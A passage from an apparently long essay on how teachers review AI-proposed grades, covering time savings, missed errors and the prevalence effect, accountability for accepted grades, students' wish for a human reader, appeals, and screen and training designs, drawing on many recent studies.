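*AI-augmented judgement in teacher performance assessment* (Ersozlu, Ledger and colleagues, 2026) reports the kind of saving that the argument is about. In their final year, trainee teachers in Australia must complete a large portfolio of lesson plans, samples of pupils' work and reflections. Assessors typically spend three or four hours on each portfolio, then compare their judgements and settle differences in moderation.

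The researchers built a tool on GPT-4 that matched passages in the portfolio to the professional standards, suggested scores and drafted feedback. Six experienced teacher educators tried it in a single workshop. They first marked a portfolio about literacy teaching without AI, then used the tool to mark one about mathematics teaching. They were told to form an initial judgement before looking at the tool's output and to check its suggestions against the portfolio.

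Average marking time fell from 79 minutes to about 13, a saving of 82%, and all six assessors saved at least 75% of their time. They also rated their workload from 0 to 100 on NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire. Mental demand fell from 90 to 45, effort from 80 to 35, and time pressure from 70 to 20.

Some of the difference may not be due to AI. The assessors always did the AI task second, just after practising on another portfolio, and the second portfolio may have been easier. The times with AI are approximate. One assessor was recorded as taking 175 minutes without AI in a session scheduled to last 90, although leaving that person out barely changes the percentage of time saved. Ersozlu and colleagues describe the results as a pilot and warn against treating them as stable effects.

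The assessors said they saved time by writing less and covering the criteria more systematically, not by examining the evidence less closely. The study's figures make this hard to accept in full. Without AI, the assessors averaged 47 words on each of about five standards, or roughly 250 words. If they read as much with AI as without it, reading took at most 13 of the original 79 minutes, and they spent more than an hour deciding on those words and writing them.

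It seems more likely that the assessors spent less time searching the portfolio, because the tool found passages for them. Searching for evidence is a large part of how an assessor reads a portfolio, though Ersozlu and colleagues count it as a burden that AI can usefully remove. An assessor who checks only whether a quoted passage supports the tool's claim can miss the candidate's best evidence, or worst mistake, in a passage the tool didn't quote.

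The assessors also had more text to check. With AI, the feedback averaged 89 words on each of nearly seven standards, or about 600 words. Just reading that would take two or three of the 13 minutes.

The assessors often changed the substance of a draft, for example by softening a firm claim that rested on thin evidence, which suggests they were not rubber-stamping. In 15% of the judgements that the researchers compared, the AI's conclusion differed from the human one, and the assessors used these cases to explain their reasoning to one another. In another 7%, the AI's feedback included evidence that the assessors had not mentioned. But the researchers planted no errors, so we don't know what share of wrong suggestions the assessors would have caught.

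The fall in mental demand is equally ambiguous. The tool may have relieved assessors of clerical work, or they may have been thinking less hard about the portfolio. Several assessors recognised this danger and said they needed to "slow down" at borderline levels, where a fluent draft could hide weak evidence. Ersozlu and colleagues share this concern and suggest that such schemes track how much AI text assessors accept unchanged and whether they check the passages it cites.

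### Saving on comments instead of reading

One reply to the workload argument is that AI should save time on writing comments while the teacher still reads everything. This can work in principle, because a teacher who spends most of her grading time on comments could save a lot of time and still read all of her students' work.

The trials provide less evidence than one might expect that AI drafts save time. Neither FeedbackWriter nor the Princeton drafts seem to have saved the assistants time, apparently because the assistants checked the drafts and sent more feedback. The extra feedback is good for students but doesn't reduce a teacher's workload. A teacher who kept her comments the same length as before might still finish sooner, but neither trial tested that.

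The trials and the portfolio workshop fit the workload argument fairly well. Assistants who apparently kept checking closely saved little or no time, while the assessors who saved 82% of their time probably read less. Three studies of different tasks don't establish a rule, but they give a school reason to doubt any vendor that promises both large time savings and a full check of long written work.

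The 12 teachers in England whom Doyle and colleagues interviewed were more optimistic, and thought that AI feedback tools could save time and make feedback less subjective. They based this on a demonstration tool that commented only on spelling, punctuation, grammar and vocabulary, and four of them had not looked at it before the interview.

A better argument for handing the comments over to AI is that it may leave teachers less strained when they judge the essays. Doyle and colleagues cite research in which teachers' judgements of students' work varied with their emotional state and mental strain. A teacher who has not had to write 90 sets of comments may judge the 91st essay better. This could be worthwhile even if it saves her no time, provided she spends the energy on reading.

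Checking also takes time that schools may forget to count. Farooq and colleagues recommend that education departments count the hours teachers spend comparing AI output with the textbook and revising the AI's feedback as part of their workload. A school that compares the old grading time only with the time an AI needs to produce a mark will overstate the time saved and leave its teachers rushing.

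### Why rare errors are easy to miss

Even teachers with plenty of time are likely to miss a larger share of the AI's errors as the AI gets better. People tend to monitor a system less closely when it is nearly always right, which is known as automation complacency. Research on visual search has also found that people are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, an effect that does not depend on trusting a machine.

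*Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) summarises the "prevalence effect". When no more than one image in ten contains a target, searchers miss more of the targets and decide more quickly that nothing is there. Researchers have found the effect in laboratories, in simulated baggage screening by trained staff and in real breast-cancer screening. The usual explanation is that people who rarely see a target come to demand stronger evidence before they report one.

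Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which 57 students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed an average of 51.1% of the cancerous ones, even though the researchers had told them the proportion in advance. The miss rate was lower when half the cells were cancerous. False alarms became less common as cancerous cells became rarer.

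If teachers respond in the same way, a more accurate AI would lead them to miss a larger share of its wrong marks but wrongly override a smaller share of its correct ones.

Adding reviewers and taking a majority vote may not help. When Epping and colleagues combined the students' answers into majority votes by groups of seven, errors fell in most conditions. But when 10% of the cells were cancerous, the groups appeared to miss slightly more of them than individuals did. A majority vote amplifies whatever most people do, and here most people were more likely than not to miss a cancerous cell.

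In their own experiment, Pesenti and colleagues had 226 people classify 150 images of galaxies as smooth or not smooth, all of which an AI had passed on as too difficult. Some participants saw a balanced mixture and others saw mostly one type. People who saw a heavily unbalanced set made more mistakes on the common type, whichever type that was, while the prevalence effect predicts more mistakes on the rare type.

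Pesenti and colleagues think this may be the "test-taker's effect". A student who has answered C to six multiple-choice questions in a row starts to doubt the seventh C, because she expects the answers to be mixed. Likewise, a reviewer who has approved 40 marks might feel that she should have found an error by now and change a correct mark, which would be a false override rather than a missed error. This explanation came from exploratory analysis, so it needs further testing.

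The two results may differ because one group expected targets to be less common than the other did. The students looking at blood cells knew how rare the targets were, while the people looking at galaxies may have assumed an even split. Teachers' expectations could differ in the same way, since one who has read that her tool is 95% accurate expects few errors and one who distrusts it expects many.

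The effect may be weaker in grading than in these experiments, which all used pictures with two possible answers. A teacher judges a whole essay rather than looking for a hidden object, and she can disagree with the AI by one point or by ten. She also has years of practice at judging essays, whereas the student participants had just learned to recognise a cancerous cell. But the effect could also be stronger, because a teacher usually gets no feedback on the errors she misses unless a student complains, and students seldom complain that a mark is too high.

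Feedback may also be part of a remedy. In a field experiment on an online platform for labelling medical images, Epping and colleagues kept the true share of cancerous cells at 20% but varied the share in the practice images, which were mixed in with the others and came with feedback on each answer. People missed fewer cancerous cells when half of the practice images were cancerous. Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no also helped.

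A school could try something similar by planting wrong marks more often than the AI makes them and telling teachers afterwards which ones they missed. The planted marks would help keep teachers alert as well as measure their detection rate. But teachers who learn to expect errors may also change more correct marks.

### Fewer errors, weaker checks

A lower detection rate does not necessarily make grades worse, because a better AI leaves fewer errors to detect. In the table below, the teacher still spends 15 hours reading all 150 essays from the earlier example. The detection rates are invented for illustration, and the figures exclude false overrides.

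| Wrong AI marks | Detection rate | Errors corrected | Errors left | Reading time per correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 60% | 18 | 12 | 50 minutes |
| 15 | 40% | 6 | 9 | 2.5 hours |
| 6 | 33% | 2 | 4 | 7.5 hours |

When the AI's errors fall from 30 to 6, the teacher's detection rate falls by almost half, but the number of students with a wrong mark drops from 12 to 4. If the AI makes fewer than 12 errors, fewer students get a wrong mark than in the first row, even if the teacher catches none of the errors.

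A student who does get a wrong mark is worse off than before, because the teacher would probably have corrected it in the first row of the table but would probably let it through in the last. Her review in the last row therefore fails the counterfactual test, even though the grades there are the most accurate in the table. If the school tells this student that a teacher checked the grade, the student has no way of knowing that the check offers less protection than it used to.

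Smaller improvements in the AI can leave the grades slightly worse. If the AI makes 10 errors instead of 15, but the teacher catches 30% of them instead of 60%, 7 errors remain instead of 6.

The last column of the table shows how long a teacher reads for each correction she makes, which increases as errors become rarer. A teacher who corrects a mark every 50 minutes can see that her reading achieves something. One who reads for 7.5 hours per correction will reasonably wonder whether her students would gain more if she spent that time planning lessons. If she starts to skim, she will find even fewer errors, which will seem to confirm that the AI needs little checking. One way to avoid this is to read only a selection of the essays.

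A detection rate can also fall without any loss of attention. Suppose a teacher catches 82% of easy errors and 31% of hard ones, as the online reviewers did in Beck and colleagues' experiment. If the AI makes 20 easy errors and 10 hard ones, she catches about 65% of them. If a new version makes only 2 easy errors but still makes 10 hard ones, she catches about 40%, although she is working as carefully as before. A school should check which kinds of error remain before it blames its reviewers for a falling detection rate.

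### The missing experiment

A search of recent preprints found no study that varies time pressure or batch size while teachers review AI-proposed grades, so estimates of how much either harms review come from other kinds of research.

*Offloading Score* (2026) cites a series of studies in which people relied more on external tools when they were short of time. It also proposes a measure of how heavily people rely on AI, and tries it on 40 people who built web applications with any AI tools they liked. Half had one hour and half had four. The paper assumes that the people with one hour would rely on AI more, and uses this assumption to check whether the measure works. The experiment was therefore not designed to test whether time pressure increases reliance, and building software under a deadline is quite different from reading a stack of essays.

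Researchers could test without much difficulty how workload and error rates affect teachers' checking of AI-proposed grades. They could give teachers 20 or 100 essays, allow 3 or 8 minutes for each, and make 5% or 20% of the proposed grades wrong. They would record which wrong grades the teachers corrected, which correct grades they made wrong, and how long they kept each essay open. Another group should grade the same essays without AI, because these teachers may also become less careful towards the end.

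## Who answers for a grade the teacher accepted

Detection rates measure only one benefit of having a teacher review AI-proposed grades. A teacher who misses most of the AI's errors may still be able to explain a grade to a student who asks about it. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, list nine roles that a person can play in an automated decision, including correcting errors, giving reasons, taking responsibility and protecting the dignity of the people it affects. They point out that judging whether adding a person has helped requires first deciding what that person is there to do.

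In grading, the three most important purposes of human review are to catch wrong marks, to have someone who can explain and defend the mark, and to give the student a human reader. An arrangement can serve one of these and fail the others. Suppose an exam board pays anonymous examiners to reread every script an AI has marked. They may catch most of the errors, but a student who wants to know why she lost four marks has nobody to ask. A teacher who reads every essay with interest gives her students a human reader, but she may never compare the AI's marks with the rubric, so wrong marks go uncorrected.

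Another teacher approves all 150 grades without reading the essays, then goes through the essay with any student who complains. Those few students get an explanation and perhaps a correction. She has to read the essay before she can explain the grade properly, because until then she can only repeat the AI's comment.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that a person working with an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failures, but this protects the system at the person's expense. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators made things worse by shutting off pumps that were sending water to the reactor. Early news coverage focused on their mistakes, even though the control room had no direct display of a crucial water level and managers had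 known for weeks about a clogged pipe without shutting the reactor down.

The same could happen with grades. A district buys the tool, the vendor decides what appears on the screen, and the school sets class sizes and deadlines. The teacher may control little more than the final approval, but her name is on the grade. For *When AI Breaks, Teachers Repair*, Yin, Karumbaiah and colleagues (2026) held focus groups with 26 teachers in the US Midwest. Several described pressure to show that they were using AI their district had paid for.

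The teacher in the workload example has 5 hours for 150 essays and can read 50 of them in full. If a parent complains about one of the other 100, the school can point out that she could have read that essay. But she didn't have time to read all 150, so every error looks like carelessness even though she could not have avoided them all.

Elish contrasts her main cases with the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer, not the technicians, whose screens had indicated that the machine had not delivered the dose. A teacher who accepts a wrong AI-proposed grade is more exposed to blame than those technicians were, because she could have found the error by reading the essay.

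Medsker and Virmani (2026) argue in *The accountability vacuum* that a required review step often works as a "liability shield", giving an organisation both a legal defence and someone to blame. They add that reviewers do unseen work for which the AI gets the credit. If a teacher corrects 30 wrong marks before releasing the grades, her school may think the tool is accurate. A teacher in Yin and colleagues' study said that automated feedback made more work because "I'm correcting the AI's feedback too."

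The comparison is limited because Elish writes about public blame for accidents that made the news, while most wrong grades probably lead to no more than a conversation after class. The argument is also weaker if the teacher chose the tool herself and had time to check its marks. Where it does apply, the remedy is to match a teacher's responsibility to the control she has. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* (2026), a review of research on AI safety for young people, describes proposals to involve teachers in buying AI systems and give them ways to challenge the systems' judgements. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) recommends taking the effectiveness of a review arrangement into account when assigning legal responsibility, to avoid "scapegoating" people for failures outside their control.

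### Someone the student can question

When a teacher's name is on a grade, the student also knows whom to ask about it. *AI as a Teaching Partner* reports that teachers in the Washington pilot often explained the AI's feedback when students questioned their scores, and that this helped restore trust in the grading.

In *I Built an AI Grading Tool*, Steven Swanson (2026), an engineering teacher, writes that the grading assistant he built has sometimes taken off points for work it missed, usually because the student had uploaded a cropped screenshot or very faint writing. The students came to him, and he looked at the work and gave the points back. Without a teacher who knew the assignment and could change the grade, they might have had to accept the lower grade.

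This is a good reason to keep a named teacher, but it doesn't mean she should take the blame for every error. Medsker and Virmani describe a 2024 case in which Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but a Canadian tribunal held the company responsible and awarded the customer C$812. A school could likewise take responsibility for the tool it bought and the time it allowed for checking, and leave the teacher to explain and correct grades.

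*Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) recounts the argument by Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, that AI can be more "auditable and accountable" than human graders often are. He has a point, since a school can give an AI the same essay under two names and compare the marks, which is hard to do with a teacher who remembers the essay. But an audit helps only if someone has access to the system and a reason to look. Houston's school district used a proprietary algorithm to evaluate its teachers, with consequences for pay and dismissals. The teachers won in court about a decade after the district introduced it, and a student with a doubtful mark needs an answer much sooner.

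### Whether students are owed a reader

Swanson built his tool after two days of field trips left him with about 450 ungraded assignments. It could grade a piece of work, write a comment and return both to the student before Swanson had seen them. One day a student told him that an encouraging comment, which Swanson had neither written nor read, had motivated him to redo the assignment and resubmit it.

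In April 2026 he removed the automatic return. The AI still drafts every grade and comment, but he now sees each one on a review screen, where he can edit, reject or return it.

The comment was accurate, and it led the student to improve his work. But it troubled Swanson that the student had received the comment as a teacher's judgement when the teacher hadn't made one. In *Strange Loops*, Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019) use the term "skeuomorphic humanity" for this kind of arrangement, in which a person appears to be involved in a decision but is not. They argue that it can alienate people, injure their dignity and deprive them of a meaningful chance to contest the decision.

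A school could end the deception by telling students that no teacher has read the work. But that would not be enough if students also need a teacher to read it. Doyle and colleagues, a team led from England's National Institute of Teaching, asked about this in interviews with 12 teachers and two online discussions with nine students aged 13 to 17. One teacher said students want to impress their teachers and interest them in who they are, and would lose their investment in work that went through an "AI marker". A student agreed that it would be demotivating to know "that no one's ever going to check it".

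Teachers also thought they would lose some of their connection with students. One said she builds rapport by telling students which parts of their writing she found interesting, and another expected to know students and "their quirks" less well. A teacher who stops reading student work may therefore be less able to catch the AI's mistakes about individual students.

The study is weak evidence at best of what students in general want, because its nine students came from two schools, had only heard a description of the tool, and spoke with a member of school staff in the room. The one student whom Farooq and colleagues interviewed in Pakistan accepted AI-written wording if it conveyed the teacher's own reading of the work, but rejected feedback that the teacher had pasted in unread. Telling students only that "AI may be used" doesn't tell them whether the feedback reflects the teacher's own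 reading. Farooq and colleagues suggest that a statement of what the teacher checked and changed would be more useful.

Even if most students want a reader, a school doesn't necessarily owe them one. Copeland (2026), in *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback*, gives one reason to think a university does: access to the instructor's expertise is a central part of what students came for, and feedback is one of the main ways they get it. In schools, the obligation may depend on the assignment. A teacher who asks a 14-year-old to write about a death in the family has invited the student to tell someone about it, and it would be wrong to let the student think someone had listened if nobody had. A teacher who assigns a page of fractions hasn't made that invitation. Some of the government-school teachers in Farooq and colleagues' study would disagree with this distinction. They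 refused to use AI even for quizzes with answer keys, because they thought students expected to see the teacher's own effort in the marking.

### The case for fast feedback

Teachers who grade without AI often don't read each assignment carefully. Swanson usually marked each assignment in a pile like the 450 "credit" or "no credit", which didn't show students what they had got wrong. Copeland calculates that reading 50 essays of 1,500 words once and writing 200 words on each adds up to 85,000 words for a single assignment. A student in Doyle and colleagues' study thought AI feedback could be more thorough because a teacher with 30 pieces to mark in a couple of days might rush.

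Speed matters too. An English teacher told Tian and colleagues that her students loved the prospect of getting quick feedback on their writing, because they normally waited two to three weeks. By then a class has usually moved on, so even excellent comments may come too late to use. In the Princeton experiment, where AI drafts led teaching assistants to comment on more answers, Mahinpei and colleagues found no sign that students rated the feedback less useful.

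Research comparing human and AI feedback has had mixed results. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026) describes a 2009 experiment by Lipnevich and Smith, who told some students that comments on their essays came from an instructor and others that they came from a computer. The label had little effect on the students' performance. In a 2025 study of a Java programming course, students improved their work more after feedback from instructors than after feedback from GPT-4. The students didn't know which they had received, so the advantage must have come from what the instructors wrote. GPT-4 is now an old model, so the gap may have narrowed.

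*Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* describes another study in which students rated AI feedback less favourably once they learned it came from AI, especially on how genuine it seemed. One student quoted in *Humanizing AI Grading* (2026) preferred teaching assistants "because they understand my effort and improvement".

That preference assumes the grader pays attention. In *A Comparative Study of Technical Writing Feedback Quality* (2026), students on a writing course rated their instructor's comments above the AI's. On an operating systems course, however, some complained of unfair and inconsistent human grading, and students often praised the AI's clear suggestions tied to the rubric. Waiting for a human grader may well be worthwhile if they read the essay carefully, but less so if they are tired and skim it.

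Students can sometimes have both fast comments and a teacher who reads their work. The Washington science class that unanimously rejected having AI grade all their work thought it would be great for checking their work before they handed it in. They could use the AI's comments to revise, and their teacher could read the final version.

### Appeals as a second check

Students who question their grades can catch errors that the teacher missed. Swanson and one of his administrators agreed that he should re-grade any contested work by hand, whether or not AI had graded it first. Appeals may be most useful for harsh marks, because the Greek teachers corrected these less fully when they came from an AI.

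Appeals rarely correct marks that are too high, because few students will ask a teacher to lower a grade. Suppose review leaves 12 wrong marks in a set of 150, six too high and six too low. If students recognise half of the low marks as wrong and contest two-thirds of those, appeals correct two marks and leave ten. If the AI tends to mark too high and ten of the 12 wrong marks are too high, appeals at the same rates correct fewer than one mark on average.

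Students cannot easily tell when a mark is too low. A student who gets 12 for an essay that deserved 15 sees a plausible number and a fluent comment that supports it. To know that the mark is wrong, she has to understand the rubric about as well as her teacher does.

The student also has to be willing to complain. Swanson has noticed that students are much quicker to tell him the AI got something wrong than to tell him that he did. This is one teacher's impression, but if it holds more widely, assuring students that their teacher has checked every grade could discourage them from appealing. If that assurance were false, students would go without the teacher's check and also be less likely to check the grades themselves.

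An error on the 2025 Massachusetts state tests was discovered because a teacher could compare essays with their scores. *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025) reports that the teacher, at an elementary school in Lowell, noticed in July that some students' scores did not fit their essays. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, the district's assistant superintendent, re-rated three of them. One score was off by one point, another was off by two, and the third went from 0 to 6 out of 7. The state education department (DESE) found that a temporary technical issue had caused wrong scores on roughly 1,400 of 750,000 essays.

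The state already had people check some of the computer's scores. According to DESE's *Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System*, a computer gives each essay in grades 3 to 8 its first score, and trained people also score 10% of the essays. If that sample was random and covered the period of the fault, people would have scored about 140 of the 1,400 essays. Yet DESE said it learned of the problem while districts were checking their preliminary results. A few badly wrong scores may be hard to spot among tens of thousands of ordinary disagreements between human and computer. Crocker-Roberge suggested that checking 10% might not be enough for high-stakes results.

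The teacher raised the problem before families would normally have received full score reports, which come out in the fall. A 0 for a good essay is also about as obvious as a scoring error can be. If the computer had given a 6 to an essay that deserved a 0, the student's family would have had little reason to complain.

After the complaint from Lowell, the state's testing contractor investigated and had all the affected essays rescored, and DESE rechecked scores in randomly selected batches. A school can do the same on a smaller scale by checking similar papers whenever an appeal succeeds. If it corrects only the contested grade, students who were misgraded in the same way but didn't complain will keep the wrong mark.

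## How the order of judgement, the screen and training affect review

An appeal can correct a mark only after the student has seen it. A school can also try to improve the teacher's check before release, by changing when she sees the AI's mark and what appears beside it, or by training her to look for errors. Some of these changes take almost no time, while others use up much of the time that the AI saves.

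### One essay in two orders

The teacher in the workload example spends 10 minutes on an essay without AI: 6 minutes reading, 1 deciding the mark and 3 writing comments. As before, the essay deserves 14 out of 20, but the AI proposes 9. The AI also drafts the comments, which she can check in a minute.

If she sees the 9 first, she is anchored to it before she starts reading. She may then look for weaknesses in the essay that would explain such a low mark. If she gives the proposal a weight of 0.4, as in the earlier example, she ends up at 12. Or she might skim the essay for 2 minutes, find nothing that rules out a 9, and approve it.

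In the other order, she reads the essay and enters 14 before the software shows her the AI's 9. She sees the five-mark gap and concludes that at least one of the marks is probably wrong. She spends two more minutes rereading the passages relevant to the criteria on which she and the AI disagree, and keeps her 14.

| Minutes spent | AI first, full reading | AI first, skimming | Teacher first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
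| Reading | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Deciding the mark | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Checking the AI's comments | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Resolving the disagreement | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 8 | 4 | 10 |
| Final mark | 12 | 9 | 14 |

Judging first saves no time on this essay, but it does over a whole class, because most essays will not produce a large disagreement. If 30 of 150 do, the teacher needs 21 hours, compared with 25 without AI. If she saw the AI's mark first, she would need 20 hours if she read everything and 10 if she skimmed. Judging first therefore takes her only an hour longer than AI-first review with full reading. It rules out the 10-hour review, where nearly all the extra saving comes from not reading the essays in full.

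Judging first does not remove anchoring completely. A teacher who first gives a 14 may still lower it to 13 after seeing the AI's 9. But the software records both of her marks, so the school can see how far she moved. In AI-first review, the software would record only that she raised the 9 to a 12. That looks like a careful correction, and the school could not tell from the log that the student is still two marks below the 14 she would have given on her own.

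The software also has to lock the teacher's first mark. Otherwise, a teacher in a hurry could enter 12 for every essay to reveal the AI's marks and then copy them. She could still do this with a lock if the system lets her enter a different final mark, though her department could spot it because her first marks would hardly vary.

### What happened when trainee teachers judged first

The experiment closest to this comparison is in *Shaping Human-AI Collaboration in Education* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AAAI conference on AI research. Its participants, 59 education students training to be teachers, predicted the final grades of 25 students from eight facts about each, including absences, study time and grades from earlier terms. They did not mark any work. Twenty-nine participants, chosen at random, saw an AI's prediction before making their own. The other 30 made a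 prediction first, then saw the AI's and could revise theirs.

The order of judgement had no significant overall effect on accuracy. When a participant and the AI agreed, the average error was 0.80 in both groups. When they disagreed, it was 0.99 for those who saw the AI's prediction first and 0.82 for those who judged first. We would expect this pattern if judging first protected people from the AI's mistakes, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

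The two groups' averages may also reflect different kinds of disagreement. Participants who saw the AI's prediction first made only one prediction of their own, so anyone who disagreed with the AI had already resisted its influence.

Participants who judged first were less confident in their answers, especially when they disagreed with the AI (5.26 on a 7-point scale, compared with 5.94 in the other group). Wang and colleagues warn that this loss of confidence can reduce trust in the AI and so lead to more errors. But on average, the less confident group made smaller errors when it disagreed with the AI, and in the study's statistical model, more confident participants made larger errors. A teacher probably should feel a little less sure when she learns that a second marker disagrees with her.

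Participants had no essay to read, so the task left out most of what makes grading slow, and judging first took little extra effort. The earlier grades also gave both groups a strong anchor. The researchers removed outlying errors before the analysis, which could have hidden some of the worst mistakes. The experiment therefore gives schools little reason to adopt or reject judging first.

Studies of human examiners are more relevant. Second examiners gave marks much closer to the first mark when they could see it, which suggests that hiding the AI's mark would make a teacher's judgement more independent. But in Ofqual's comparison, a single blind re-mark was less accurate than a sighted review. The benefit of marking before seeing the AI's mark depends on what the teacher does when the two marks differ.

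A teacher who has already committed herself to a grade may give the AI's too little weight. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists underweighted the predictions and also treated them as independent of their own information. A teacher who has settled on a 14 could similarly dismiss a correct 11 from the AI. If the AI agrees with her, she could mistake this for independent confirmation, when both may have given credit for the same fluent but empty paragraph.

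### AI as a second marker

A school can hide the AI's mark from the teacher unless it differs greatly from the teacher's own. Gobrecht, Tuma and colleagues (2024) made an early proposal of this kind in *Beyond Human Subjectivity and Error*. They adapted the levels of autonomy used for self-driving cars into a scale from manual to fully autonomous grading. They recommended starting near the manual end, with an AI that marks in the background and flags large discrepancies for a person to inspect.

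Four tutors and a model built by Gobrecht and colleagues re-marked 1,600 exam answers from 16 university courses. The model's marks differed from the official grades by a median of 11% of the available marks, compared with 20% for the tutors. The model had an advantage because it had learned from official grades at the same university, while the tutors had not graded these courses before. Gobrecht and colleagues suggested recording how often an alert leads to a changed grade, so that a school can judge whether the alerts are worth the time.

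Olivos, Kamelski and Ascui-Gac (2025), in *Assessing instructor-AI cooperation for grading essay-type questions in an introductory sociology course*, tested AI as a "second grader" on 70 handwritten six-question exams that an instructor and two teaching assistants had marked. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini mark every answer 100 times under each setting and averaged the results. Without model answers, the AI gave higher marks than the human graders, and its marks correlated only moderately with theirs. The correlation was stronger when the researchers supplied model answers.

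Olivos and colleagues propose a statistical limit for deciding which exams need another look. They calculate the average difference between the AI and human marks, then the range that should contain 95% of the differences. They treat an exam whose difference falls outside this range as an outlier that someone should reassess.

The rule keeps the reviewer's workload small, but it flags about 5% of exams, or three or four out of 70, whether the marking is excellent or poor. If a tired teacher becomes erratic, the differences spread out and the limits widen, so her errors have to be larger to trigger a flag. Because the range is centred on the average difference, a teacher who marks the whole class three points too low may never trigger one.

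A fixed limit, such as two marks, avoids these problems but can produce far too many flags. *ChatGPT for automated grading of short answer questions in mechanical ventilation* (2025) compared AI and human marks for answers about machines that help patients breathe. On a 10-point scale, 63% of the answers had marks more than one point apart, which the paper treats as unacceptable in a high-stakes exam. At that rate, a teacher with 150 essays would have to recheck about 95 of them. The AI was harsher on average, but correcting for this would not help much. If the differences follow a bell curve, their spread implies that about half the answers would still have marks more than one point apart.

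A teacher who sees a flag should also check separately whether the error exists and how many points to deduct for it. *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) compared an AI's grading of mathematical proofs with that of graduate and undergraduate assistants. Disagreements between the two groups of assistants often arose because one had missed an error. When the AI disagreed with the assistants, it had often found a real error but deducted more points than they did. It also sometimes marked students down for solving a problem differently from the instructor.

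In AlGhamdi's computer graphics exam, comparing the human and AI marks led to more corrections of the human marks than of the AI's, which suggests what a second marker can find. But AlGhamdi knew which mark was whose when resolving the disagreements, so anchoring could have influenced those decisions. A colleague who sees both marks without knowing their source would at least be free of automation bias.

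When teachers mark everything themselves and then reread the work AI flags, AI has the kind of role the University of Cambridge describes as a "second pair of eyes", useful for detecting errors and checking consistency. This doesn't reduce the time spent marking, so a school that brought in AI to save hours would need to save them elsewhere, for example in drafting comments.

### Changing the screen

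In Canvas, the AI fills in the ratings, so a teacher can release its grade just by submitting it. If the mark field started empty, submitting without entering a mark would produce no grade. The FeedbackWriter trial did not test whether empty boxes help, because both groups had them. An empty field is also a weak protection if the AI's mark appears next to it, because that mark may influence the teacher before she types her own.

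The evidence for showing the teacher the passage on which the AI based each rating is better, though indirect. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes research in which explanations increased people's trust in both correct and incorrect AI suggestions. Sources encouraged people to rely on correct suggestions and discouraged them from accepting incorrect ones. A highlighted passage resembles a source because the teacher can check the AI's claim against it in seconds.

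Highlighting works less well when the AI's comment is that something is missing. If the comment is that an essay never considers an opposing view, there is no passage to highlight, and the teacher must read the whole essay to check. A highlight can also mislead her by drawing her attention to one good sentence and away from the paragraph that contradicts it.

Schools could also require teachers to give a reason for accepting a proposed mark. In most software, accepting a mark takes one click, while changing it takes thought and typing. The online reviewers in Beck and colleagues' experiment rejected fewer figures when they had to type in a correction, so small differences in effort seem to affect decisions. Asking for a reason either way would make the effort more equal.

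In her interview with Dolan, Megalokonomou called for "structured checks and clear accountability mechanisms", but the Greek experiment did not test any. Writing reasons for 150 grades would take 50 minutes at 20 seconds each, and a busy teacher would soon start pasting in "meets the rubric". Asking the teacher to select the sentence in the essay that best supports the grade might work better, because she could not do it sensibly without opening the essay.

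### When an explanation helps

Suppose the AI explains its grade of 9 by writing that the third paragraph has no evidence. The teacher finds two good sources there and knows the AI has made a mistake. If the AI instead writes that the argument "lacks depth", that is true of many student essays, including plenty that deserve a 14. The teacher cannot easily disprove it, and it makes the 9 look like a considered judgement.

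An explanation helps most when it makes a specific claim that a teacher can check quickly. Many make no such claim, which may be one reason the results so far have been disappointing. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) concludes, citing several studies, that explanations alone do not reduce over-reliance. Most of the research it reviews concerns choices between right and wrong answers, so the results may not carry over to marks on a 20-point scale.

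Goulas and colleagues registered a trial in 2025 that would directly test how explanations affect teachers. Some teachers would see an AI grade alone, and others would see the same grade with a one-sentence rationale and some context about the task and rubric. The trial still lists no results.

The planned outcomes include how often teachers accept correct grades and how often they accept wrong ones. Measuring both is essential. If a rationale raised acceptance of correct grades from 70% to 85% and of wrong grades from 40% to 55%, teachers would probably say that they trusted the tool more and found it easier to use, but they would be passing on more errors. A useful rationale has to reduce acceptance of wrong grades without reducing acceptance of correct ones.

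Even if the teachers who get the rationale clearly do better, the extra rubric context they also get might be the reason. The rationale is also one sentence long, which makes it much less persuasive than the paragraph of feedback that many grading tools write for each criterion.

In the paper on their first experiment, Goulas and colleagues recommend that AI tools signal competence and accountability, so that teachers examine AI advice as critically as advice from a person. This fits poorly with their explanation that teachers left harsh marks in place because they saw the AI as capable and responsible. If that explanation is right, making a tool look more competent could lead teachers to check less. It seems safer to show on the screen where the tool tends to fail.

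### Can training make teachers better reviewers?

Goulas and colleagues also recommend training teachers in bias detection, common AI errors and explainability, but they did not test any training. Megalokonomou told Monash Business School in August 2026, "It's not enough to just tell people AI can be wrong." At the time, her team was developing a programme to show teachers when their own judgement is likely to be wrong.

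A small experiment in Estonia supports her doubts about simple warnings. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, gave 36 students in their last year of school eight maths puzzles, each with an answer from ChatGPT. Half the answers were wrong. Before starting, 19 students spent about four minutes reading a text about how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it well. The others read only a short general introduction.

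| | Accepted wrong answers | Accepted correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General introduction | 55.9% | 80.9% |
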